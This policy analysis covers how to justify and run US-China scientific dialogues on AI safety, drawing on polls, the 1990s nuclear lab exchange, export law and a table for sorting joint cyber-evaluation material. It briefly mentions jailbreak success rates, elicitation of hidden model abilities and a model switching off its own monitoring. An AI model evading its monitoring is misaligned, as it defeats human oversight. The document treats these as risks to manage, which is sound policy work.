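#### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the official talks were meant to stop non-state actors from getting powerful AI models, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By September, Washington also wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (Reuters, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026).

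This reason should persuade security officials and many conservatives, because both governments fear terrorists and can say so without trusting each other. It also suits public opinion. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

Critics can reply that China is part of the problem, since Chinese companies release powerful models that anyone can download. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. They see this as a reason to talk. A critic could answer that Beijing can tighten its own rules without a meeting, so an organiser should be able to say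 what the Chinese side would learn from one.

#### Learning about China

Jeannette Chu, senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made a tougher case for the official talks in July. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it shows Americans what China is doing with AI and what has failed there. Chow reported that Chu also asked why Washington would cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

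Finding Chinese weaknesses is the reason most likely to win over someone who distrusts China, but it is the worst one for scientists to give. If Americans advertise a meeting this way, a Chinese professor who attends may face an espionage inquiry at home. American critics can also object that the Chinese will learn about American weaknesses at the same meeting.

#### Preventing accidents and crises

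Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before something goes wrong. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the Brookings talks, gave the example in May of one country mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Diplomats and military officers are used to this reasoning, because Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. The argument also gets stronger as relations worsen. Critics will call the meetings talk for its own sake, and can add that Beijing has been hard to reach in past emergencies.

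#### Safety as a global public good

Participants at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice called AI safety a global public good, something that benefits everyone, including those who have not paid for it. Scientists, foundations and smaller countries tend to like this language, but Americans are less keen. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation of AI, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

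Critics can call this reason a surrender of American sovereignty. They may also recognise Beijing's vocabulary, because China has promoted a "Global AI Governance Initiative" since October 2023. The phrase "global governance" is probably today's closest equivalent to the word "peace" in 1957. Beijing's support doesn't make the idea wrong, but a scientist who uses the phrase in Washington will have to explain how the proposal differs from China's.

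#### Averting human extinction

Sanders gave this reason for his panel, and many of the scientists who take part in IDAIS sincerely believe it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the danger. Critics will therefore say that the scientists exaggerate, or that they want America to stop while China catches up. Scientists who have never called for a pause can say so, but those who have should expect to defend that position, even if the meeting is about something else.

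#### Choosing among them

In Washington, the talks are easiest to defend as a way to prevent crises and criminal misuse of AI, because both reasons still apply if China remains a rival. Participants who came because they fear AI could cause human extinction should admit it when asked, since most have already said so in print and denying it would look worse than believing it.

Borrowing the administration's vocabulary is risky. In May, Trump said he had discussed "standard guardrails" for AI with Xi, a phrase that Gizmodo found too vague to mean much. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that by September the two governments were talking about guardrails while Trump rejected them in public. A scientist who had adopted the word in May to sound official would have seemed to be contradicting the president by September.

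### Chips in return for safety

Beijing wants Washington to lift its controls on exports of advanced AI chips. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls removed. This suggests an obvious bargain, in which Washington would ease the controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures.

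The case for trading chips is that they are one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing has asked for, and governments often trade one kind of concession for another. Opponents of export controls, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls shut American firms out of a huge market and push China towards self-sufficiency. If Huang is right, the United States would give up little by selling the chips.

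Scott Singer nevertheless thinks Washington should reject any such deal. He supports dialogue, and convenes Track 2 meetings of American and Chinese AI experts for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He wants narrow talks about extreme risks, arguing that managing them is in both countries' interest. A chip deal would undermine that argument. If China benefits from making its own models safe, Americans will ask why they should give it chips for doing so, and if Beijing expects chips in return, it has a reason to delay safety work until they arrive. It would also be hard to check whether China was keeping its promises, and the United States could not take the chips back if China broke them.

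Even discussing the bargain could damage a scientists' channel. Critics could say that the Chinese scientists came for the chips and that their American counterparts were lobbying for them. The offer might also not interest Beijing much. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. According to CSIS, none had reportedly reached China by the May summit because Chinese authorities were restricting purchases.

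An organiser can state in the invitation that export controls are not on the agenda. Chinese participants may raise them anyway, and the Americans can listen and reply that the group takes no position. If a joint statement mentions chips at all, critics will probably ignore the rest of it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The public's view of cooperation with China depends heavily on the kind of cooperation the pollster describes. The most detailed recent survey is the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), which YouGov conducted in early May. American Compass, a conservative think tank, campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, but its chip question included arguments from both sides. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) reports a separate poll from later that month. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which supports AI regulation, surveyed likely voters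 in January. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| American Compass, 1,000 people | Whether to "prohibit the sale of any AI chips to China", sell only less advanced ones, or sell the best | 58% prohibit, 33% less advanced, 9% best |
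| American Compass, same poll | Whether Trump ought to seek a deal to "increase economic cooperation" or "take a hard line" | 66% deal, 12% hard line |
| YouGov, 1,068 people | Whether US companies "should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies" | 10% should, 53% should not, 36% not sure |
| YouGov, same poll | The same question about medical research | 39% should, 31% should not, 30% not sure |
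| AI Policy Institute, 2,830 people | Which goal matters more: "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and preserving US advantage, or developers' "freedom to innovate" | 69% enemies, 21% freedom |
| AI Policy Institute, same poll | Whether to "limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with China", Russia and other adversaries | 50% support, 23% oppose, 27% not sure |
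| AP-NORC | Whether it is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and to compete with China | About 80% for control, slightly under half for competing |

Americans also favoured diplomacy in 2025, when relations were worse. The Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, commissioned a survey that June, shortly after Trump's large tariff increases (The Star, *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals*, 2026). Zhou (2026) reported in the state-run China Daily that 59% of respondents wanted Washington to work more closely with China's government on diplomatic issues.

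These answers are consistent, since people can want Trump to make deals with Xi and still not want China to have American AI. Even among the people American Compass classed as "China Hawks", 55% preferred economic cooperation to further separation. Scientists' talks fall somewhere between diplomacy, which is fairly popular, and sharing AI research, which is not. The questions in the table do not mention scientists or safety research, so the answers don't show whether people support or oppose a safety dialogue.

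The gap between AI and medicine in YouGov's poll suggests that the purpose of the research matters. The words "artificial intelligence" may be enough to turn people against safety work, even if an organiser hopes they will see it as something like medicine. More than a third of respondents had no opinion on sharing AI research, and many of them may adopt the first description they hear.

Poll results on slowing AI development for safety also vary with the wording. Gallup found that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but its question did not mention China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters still chose stricter rules when the question mentioned a possible loss of America's lead. Respondents to the Politico poll were split.

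Public opinion gives a channel only limited protection, because the people most able to harm the channel are committee chairs, visa officers and nervous donors, who rarely consult polls before acting. A friendly legislator can still use the AP-NORC figures to show that worrying about control of AI is not a fringe position.

### Does it help to be a hawk?

Political scientists have studied whether presidents who are hawks, favouring a hard line against rivals, can make peace more easily than doves, who favour conciliation. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" expresses this idea. Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, and many people believe that this protected him when he visited Beijing in 1972.

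Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this with a series of survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read versions of the same story that differed in some detail, such as whether the leader making a conciliatory move was known as a hawk or a dove. They found that hawks were better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether the effort succeeded or failed. This is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but an organiser cannot work out from approval of imaginary presidents how many real senators a hawk would win over.

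In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use a formal model and historical evidence to argue that a dovish president can make a recommendation of an arms treaty more credible by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Without that endorsement, listeners cannot tell whether the treaty is good, because a dove might recommend any treaty. The president may have to offer something in return, which the model treats as a side payment. While seeking the Senate's consent to the New START treaty in 2010, for instance, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

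The historical evidence for the saying is mixed. Kreps and colleagues note that some studies find leaders acting against type, while others find them behaving as expected. Hawks can also act against type only occasionally, because if they regularly made concessions, people would stop thinking of them as hawks.

Scientists differ from presidents in ways that weaken the comparison. Most voters know nothing about a computer scientist's views on China, so a scientist can't surprise them by acting against reputation. Scientists also have no power to make concessions, and they mainly need to persuade a few hundred officials and staff members. But the credibility problem still seems to apply. A sceptic learns very little when someone who has always favoured cooperation with China says that a meeting is harmless. The same assurance from Chu, who worked on export controls, would be more convincing.

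A hawkish explainer can be a liability abroad. Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that the adversary may respond less well to a hawk's gestures, which could offset the advantage at home. A friendly comparison can also go wrong. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a conservative argument for a deal, the columnist describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans who offer the Cold War as a model of cooperation should remember that it puts China in the Soviet Union's position.

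The best spokesperson is therefore someone with a record of caution about China who has seen the agenda and supports the meeting on its merits. This could be a former export control official, a retired officer or a scientist who has publicly opposed selling chips to Beijing. Singer, for example, says which concession he would refuse before he asks for talks. The organiser should not pay the spokesperson to endorse the meeting or expect to control what they say. A second spokesperson from the other political camp would help if control of Congress changes. Neither should have to run the sessions, which need someone the Chinese participants trust.

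### One meeting described in three ways

Suppose American and Chinese scientists plan to meet in Singapore for three days to compare ways of testing whether an AI model would help criminals break into hospital computers. The organiser could announce the meeting in any of the following ways.

| Description | Likely objection in Washington | Likely objection in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientists from two great nations will unite to save humanity from AI." | They exaggerate the danger and want to slow American companies down. | Few, and state media may quote it. |
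| "American experts will learn how well China tests its models and where the gaps are." | The Chinese will learn the same about us. | The meeting is a cover for espionage. |
| "Scientists will compare published methods for testing whether AI would help criminals attack hospitals. Export controls are not on the agenda." | China shelters hackers, so why help it? | The Americans are treating China as a suspect. |

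The first description accurately states what some participants hope for but leaves out what they will do. It also raises expectations far beyond what three days in Singapore can deliver, so the meeting will look like a failure afterwards. The second might please a sceptical senator but would probably drive away the Chinese participants.

The third has the advantage of being dull, but it still draws an objection in Washington. The objection has some force because American officials have long accused China of sponsoring hackers. The spokesperson can answer that the methods are already public and that American hospitals are safer if fewer models anywhere will help an attacker. The organiser can answer the objection in Beijing by making clear that participants will also discuss American models, using the same methods.

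The organiser should give the third description to everyone, including the sponsor, the State Department and the Chinese universities. If Congress received the second description and Beijing the first, and a reporter obtained both, each government would have grounds to think it had been deceived, and no spokesperson could restore their trust.

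## Deciding what may be shared

The organisers of the imagined Singapore meeting could describe it safely because they had promised to discuss only published methods. But much useful safety work involves unpublished material, so somebody must decide what each side may tell the other. American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists held an exchange under such decisions in the 1990s, supervised by several government departments. A spying scandal ended it within five years, although nobody has shown that the exchange gave away a secret.

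### The exchange between nuclear weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists had visited each other informally since the late 1970s. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, toured tunnels at China's Lop Nur test site and took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of them associated with intelligence analysis. What the visitors learned about the tunnels later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. Critics came to see the contacts as a way for China to obtain American secrets, but in this case the United States gained information about China's weapons.

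A formal exchange followed in 1994. The US government wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests and suspected Chinese organisations of supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan. It therefore wanted the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons, to learn how weapons laboratories support arms control.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1994 | The State Department asks the Energy Department to start contacts between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts |
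| January 1995 | The American laboratory directors propose a programme, which CAEP accepts that year |
| 1996–1997 | Workshops identify topics, and joint projects begin |
| 21 July 1998 | The two sides open a joint demonstration near Beijing of ways to protect nuclear material |
| January 1999 | A congressional committee completes a secret report on Chinese espionage, and the White House releases some of its conclusions |
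| February 1999 | Chinese institutions start cancelling activities |
| 25 May 1999 | The committee publishes a declassified version |

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) described the exchange while it was still running. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three laboratories. The Americans sent no money to China, and each side paid its own costs. For the 1998 demonstration, the Chinese provided a vault-like room, nuclear material and measuring instruments. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The demonstration would show managers how to keep thieves out and notice if anything was missing.

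The exchange occupied only about two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, but a group led by the State Department had to approve every topic. The group included members from the Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House. In 1995 it approved work on safeguarding nuclear material, monitoring technology, atmospheric science and the technical side of verifying a test ban. It later added export controls to the list.

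Marco Di Capua, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, described the security measures for exchanges with China in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Counterintelligence officers checked Chinese visitors' backgrounds and briefed Americans before and after each trip. The Americans travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. The American embassy in Beijing had to clear every visit.

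The Chinese also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the tremors from mining explosions, which would help analysts distinguish these explosions from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. Soviet scientists, by contrast, had accepted American seismometers near their own test site in 1986.

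### What the Cox committee alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee's staff learned about nuclear espionage only in mid-October. Three years earlier, a stranger had approached the CIA with a secret Chinese document containing details of the W-88, the warhead on America's Trident submarine missiles.

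The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated the weapons laboratories. Only 35 of the roughly 900 unclassified pages in its report, and 13 of the 1,886 references, dealt with nuclear weapons. John Spratt, a Democratic member, admitted in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the record on nuclear espionage was thin because time had been short.

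The Cox Report's passage on the exchange was milder than the rest. Di Capua (1999) quoted it in *The Cox Report and the US* before replying to it. The committee wrote that visits let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions and so "facilitate the targeting" of weapons scientists by Chinese intelligence. It also accused the Chinese scientists of misleading the United States about their aims. Di Capua read this as a charge that the exchange was a pipeline for nuclear secrets, which goes beyond the passage he quoted, where the committee described an opportunity for spies. That worry was reasonable, and the scientists could not disprove it, because any meeting gives a spy some opportunity.

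### Wen Ho Lee

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the laboratory. In December prosecutors charged him with moving a large amount of restricted data to an insecure computer. They did not charge him with spying, but they argued that his release would endanger the nuclear balance and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail.

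Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge who released him apologised to him. In September 2000 the *Times* conceded that "we fell short of our standards" in its coverage. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, thinks the charge understated years of "egregious security violations". He also notes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at the laboratory.

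Lee's case made the Cox committee's claims much easier to believe, because readers who would never study warhead design could follow a story about a named suspect at a particular laboratory. The charges against him did not concern the exchange, but the exchange also involved Los Alamos and China, and few people outside the laboratories could have told the two apart.

The exchange, however, had begun to collapse before most Americans had heard of Lee. In February, China's test institute postponed work on verifying the test ban, and another institute put off an American visit. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, cancelled his trip to a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official at an American weapons laboratory would only inflame passions. Lee's arrest and prosecution made the work much harder to restart.

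### What the Stanford assessment disputed

Johnston and colleagues accused the committee of giving readers no way to tell what China had stolen from what it had read in public sources or worked out for itself. They found no published evidence linking Chinese weapons to American designs, apart from the document about the W-88. They doubted that stolen computer programs would be enough to build a new warhead without testing it. They also pointed out that the United States had deployed three kinds of neutron bomb, although the committee had stated that it never deployed one.

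They acknowledged that their case was limited, since supporting evidence might still be secret. Di Capua had a personal interest in the part about the exchange because he had helped write its bilingual guide to protecting nuclear material. His strongest point was that the committee had never mentioned the exchange's security measures.

The committee was right about espionage in general. In April 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the director of central intelligence that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and had probably developed its weapons faster as a result. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. It also recommended a separate study of the value of scientific contacts to the United States, including their value for nuclear safety.

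The committee, too, had complained that the government had never properly weighed the exchanges' risks against their benefits. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that the committee had not tried to do so either. If officials had made such an assessment in 1997, the exchange's defenders could have shown it to Congress two years later.

### Whether government approval protected the exchange

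Approval did not save the exchange. The departments that supervised it belonged to a Democratic administration, and Republicans in Congress were attacking that administration's whole policy towards China. The State Department's approval was therefore unlikely to impress them. Di Capua's colleagues had foreseen the danger, and their list of risks included mishaps, "real or perceived", that could end the programme or people's careers.

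Supervision kept the scientists to subjects they could defend afterwards. Hecker had wanted the two sides to discuss the safety of nuclear weapons themselves and do basic research together, but officials allowed neither. He found the bureaucracy stifling and believes Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because of it. But if the two sides had been discussing the safety of weapons when the scandal broke, the leak charge would have been far harder to answer.

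Approval also settled whether the exchange had been lawful, which became an issue when Hecker tried to revive it. In January 2004 the Chinese side asked for a letter from a senior American official stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, wanted to resume the work, but he could get the Bush administration to agree only to "legal", not to "beneficial", because the Cox committee's claims had persuaded too many people that only China had gained. The Chinese would not drop the condition. Chinese newspapers had spread the story that China stole its bomb, and the bomb's designers felt humiliated.

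Cooperation on nuclear security with China's civilian institutes continued, but the exchange between the weapons laboratories never resumed. Chinese weapons scientists kept working with Russian ones, while the Americans lost one of their few ways to learn about China's weapons complex.

The lesson from Brooks's difficulty over a single word is that somebody has to record what their country gained from the talks, as well as what its scientists are approved to do. After each meeting, the organiser could write a page on what the Americans learned, ask a responsible official to confirm it, and publish as much of it as possible. The organiser could also publish the security rules from the start.

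Hecker's own account gives the critics a better argument than anything the committee wrote about the exchange. He thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in American designs, because knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful after a design goes out of date. CAEP later rebuilt itself as a modern scientific institution, apparently on the American model. Neither fences around classified areas nor a list of approved topics could have prevented that. Cancelling the exchange would not have prevented it either, because most of this learning probably came through universities and open publications.

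### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks on its nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons this was possible. Both countries plainly gained if neither could fire a weapon by accident or mutiny, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon.

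China asked for the same help during Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, and he passed on the request. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty bans assistance to keep new states from getting nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. But American secrecy law would have been an obstacle anyway. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that China had got help from Russia instead.

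The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared several such cases. According to the summary of his work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sharing gets harder as the safety technology gets more complex. An engineer can explain the idea of a weapon lock in a conversation, but fitting a sophisticated one requires understanding the weapon, so each side has to expose things it would rather hide. In AI, telling a rival that a model should not be able to switch off its own monitoring gives away nothing, but helping to build that monitoring may require knowing how the rival's model works.

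### The drilling ship

In 1985 the Ocean Drilling Program, in which the United States and its allies studied the sea floor, invited the Soviet Academy of Sciences to join as a full partner. The National Science Foundation and the State, Commerce and Defense Departments all approved. In February 1987, days before an American delegation was to sign the agreement in Moscow, Pentagon officials asked for the invitation to be reconsidered because they feared that Soviet scientists aboard the drilling ship would acquire sensitive technology. Agres reports in *U.S. Disinvites Soviets From Ocean Research* that President Reagan then barred the Soviet Union from the programme.

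The Pentagon worried about exposing equipment, not knowledge of the sea floor. Scientists who live on the ship for weeks can study its machinery, which they couldn't do by reading a paper about a rock core. The programme might have met this objection by sharing cores and data while keeping Soviet scientists off the ship, but it had offered full partnership and was about to sign. Organisers who separate access to results from access to tools at the beginning can give up access to the tools and still share the results.

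The episode also shows that an early approval may not last. The Defense Department had agreed in 1985, when the offer was still a proposal, but changed its position when the ceremony was near. The organiser of a long project should ask the departments again before announcing anything.

### The Wolf Amendment

Those decisions each applied to one project or request. In 2011, acting on the same suspicion, Congress barred NASA from using its money for bilateral work with China. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added the ban to a spending bill, and Congress has kept renewing it in later spending laws.

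The Wolf Amendment reverses the burden of proof. Whereas Cox's committee had to persuade people that contacts were dangerous, NASA has to certify to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that a proposed activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology to China and will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. Few officials like to certify that a risk is zero. NASA has occasionally done so, for example to let American researchers apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. The ban also permits some work involving several countries.

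People tend to apply such a rule more widely than its wording requires. In 2013 staff at a NASA research centre turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets. Wolf himself objected that the law did not require this, and NASA reversed the decision. The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and spending even a very small sum can violate it. In 2011 congressional auditors ruled that the office had broken the ban by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. An organiser who hopes to bring someone from that office to a bilateral AI dialogue should ask about the ban first.

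Legislators still use it to question individual scientists. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar, Chairman Grassley Alert NASA, FBI to CCP-Linked Research Collaboration* (February 2026) described letters about a Stanford professor who had published with a Chinese research centre that belongs to CAEP. One paper with only Stanford and Chinese authors acknowledged NASA funding. The two chairmen wrote that this raised questions about potential violations, and asked NASA how it monitors grants after awarding them. They did not establish that anyone had broken the law.

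The letters also pointed out that CAEP has been since 1997 on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. One department blacklisted the academy while others were supervising joint work with it. Both decisions may have been sensible, but an organiser would struggle to explain that to a hostile committee without a written record.

### Comparing areas of AI safety research

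Bucknall and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to work out which AI safety topics rivals can share. They considered whether joint work might make AI everywhere more capable of harm, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or let a dishonest partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then examined four areas of research.

| Area | What it includes | Chief danger | Suitability |
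|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or the computing power used to train it | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security | Better |
| Protocols | Common safety procedures and definitions of an AI incident | A government may bend the standard to suit itself | Better |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and testing software | The rival may use them for other work | Harder |
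| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | The tests may show how to get more out of a model | Harder |

Protocols and verification both did well, protocols because they mostly record what both sides already know, and verification because a good check can confirm one claim without revealing anything else. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with cameras of an agreed resolution. A dishonest partner could still build a flaw into a verification tool in order to cheat, so the paper suggests developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

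These are expert judgements, since nobody has measured how much a rival gained from each kind of joint project. The paper also leaves out the benefits, so a low-risk subject could still be a waste of time. Two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and has an interest in finding that cooperation is possible. But the paper ranks evaluations among the harder areas, which suggests that it is not careless advocacy.

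Support for including testing is somewhat stronger in newer work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists certain risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, among the areas where competitors can gain from cooperating. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it is better read as a sign that other scientists accept their approach than as independent confirmation. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, proposes sharing only some parts of testing. The two countries would discuss how to organise a safety test but withhold the exact tricks that make a model misbehave. They could also compare filters and other safeguards outside the model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

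The proposal fits what both sides already publish. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the lab's methods were converging with American and British ones. An American who explains a method that Shanghai already uses reveals little. Organisers can find such common ground without a meeting by comparing the two countries' public policies and company documents, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* did with more than forty of them.

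### When safety knowledge helps a rival

Some methods make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn higher ratings. This discourages harmful replies and also produces a much better product, so a company that teaches the technique to a competitor helps it improve its product as well as its safety.

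Sharing test methods raises a different problem, because a new method may also improve the rival's model. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, testers have to get its best performance, since a criminal may try harder than an ordinary user. They look for instructions that bring out hidden ability, a practice called elicitation. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, turned out to improve their answers on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some products.

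Even the test questions can help developers who want a dangerous ability, because a good measure of that ability shows them whether they are making progress. Some test results reveal weaknesses, such as the wording that gets past a company's safeguards or the part of a power grid that an AI attacker would reach first.

Hecker's observation about laboratories makes the *Foreign Affairs* proposal less safe than it sounds. If knowing how to do something outlasts any particular result, then "how to run a test" may be the more valuable half of what Americans know. But Americans want Chinese laboratories to get better at finding dangerous behaviour, whereas they did not want CAEP to get better at weapons research. According to the essay, standard tricks for defeating safeguards worked 94% of the time on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 8% of the time on comparable American models.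 Anyone can download the DeepSeek model, so better Chinese testing would protect Americans too, though it would also give Chinese developers some general skill they could use elsewhere.

### Export rules

Three parts of American export law matter most to an organiser. The first covers published information. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, do not generally restrict information that anyone can obtain, such as a paper on an open website. They also exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish and intend to. Research can lose this exemption if a sponsor has the right to block publication.

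A talk at a private workshop does not count as publication, because the public could not attend. The privacy that lets participants speak freely therefore removes the licence exemption that published research has. Putting the paper online before the meeting solves this. Much unpublished safety research also needs no licence, because it involves no controlled technology, but somebody has to check that.

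Controlled technology can also be "exported" without leaving the country. If an American shows it or explains it aloud to a Chinese citizen in California, the regulations treat this as an export to China, unless the listener is a permanent resident of the United States. The organiser therefore needs to know participants' citizenship as well as their employers, and should apply the rule to everyone, since singling out people with Chinese names would be unfair and useless.

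Finally, the law can restrict help as well as information. Americans need a licence to support certain activities in China, including work on weapons of mass destruction, some military intelligence and the production of advanced chips, even if their help involves nothing secret. Separate State Department rules cover assistance with military equipment. Comparing tests of a commercial chatbot is far from these activities, but advising a Chinese military institute on making its AI more reliable could fall within them.

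The Entity List can change while organisers are planning a dialogue, so they should check it when they send invitations and again the week before the meeting. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the IDAIS meeting in Beijing a year earlier. Americans may still discuss published work with people from a listed organisation, but sending them unpublished technology or software may require a licence.

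### Research-security laws

Export law controls what a scientist may share, and research-security laws attach conditions to federal money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires research agencies to refuse grants to people in "malign" foreign talent programmes, through which governments such as China's recruit scientists on terms that may conflict with their duties at home. An American scientist who is offered a title or stipend by a Chinese co-host should have the university's lawyers read the terms before accepting.

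Some legislators want to go much further. In 2025 the House attached the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal research funds to scientists who had recently collaborated with institutions linked to China and other adversaries, and writing a paper together could have counted. A rule covering the previous several years could penalise scientists for joint papers that were legal at the time. Congress left the act out of the final law that December, but its supporters can attach it to another bill, so organisers should check each year's defence and spending bills for similar clauses.

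### Sorting the contents of a joint test

Suppose the scientists who met in Singapore now want to run the same test in both countries. Each side will run its own models on its own computers, ask them to break into a mock hospital network, and compare results with the other side. Before anyone writes to the Chinese participants, the American organiser decides what may be shared.

| Part of the test | Publish | Review first | Keep at home |
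|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A description of a mock network whose flaws the software makers have already fixed | The software that runs it | Plans of real hospital networks and unfixed flaws |
| Method | Time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules | Ways of using one model to attack another | Instructions and training that bring out a model's strongest attacks |
| Results | Total scores for models that anyone can download | Scores for unreleased models and records of single attempts | Classified findings |
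| Safeguards | The general types of filter | How often each type fails | The model's inner workings and the company's live monitoring |

The software needs review, even though its flaws are old and it looks harmless. A developer could have a model practise on it thousands of times, until the model became a better attacker. The reviewers might release a version with a few sample tasks and withhold the rest.

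The reviewers should include an export lawyer, a security specialist who is not going to the meeting, and someone from the company that owns the model. They record each decision with a reason and a date. The organiser publishes approved material before discussing it. Publication provides legal protection and lets critics see exactly what China received.

Even a single number can be hard to clear for release. Suppose an American model completes 12 of 40 tasks with ordinary instructions and 22 with a method that only its developer knows. The team can publish the 12 if the company agrees. Nobody proposes to share the method, but the Chinese would learn from the 22 alone that much better instructions exist and are worth looking for, so the reviewers withhold it. The published report then has to state that the score reflects ordinary instructions, since readers might otherwise take 12 for the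 most the model can do.

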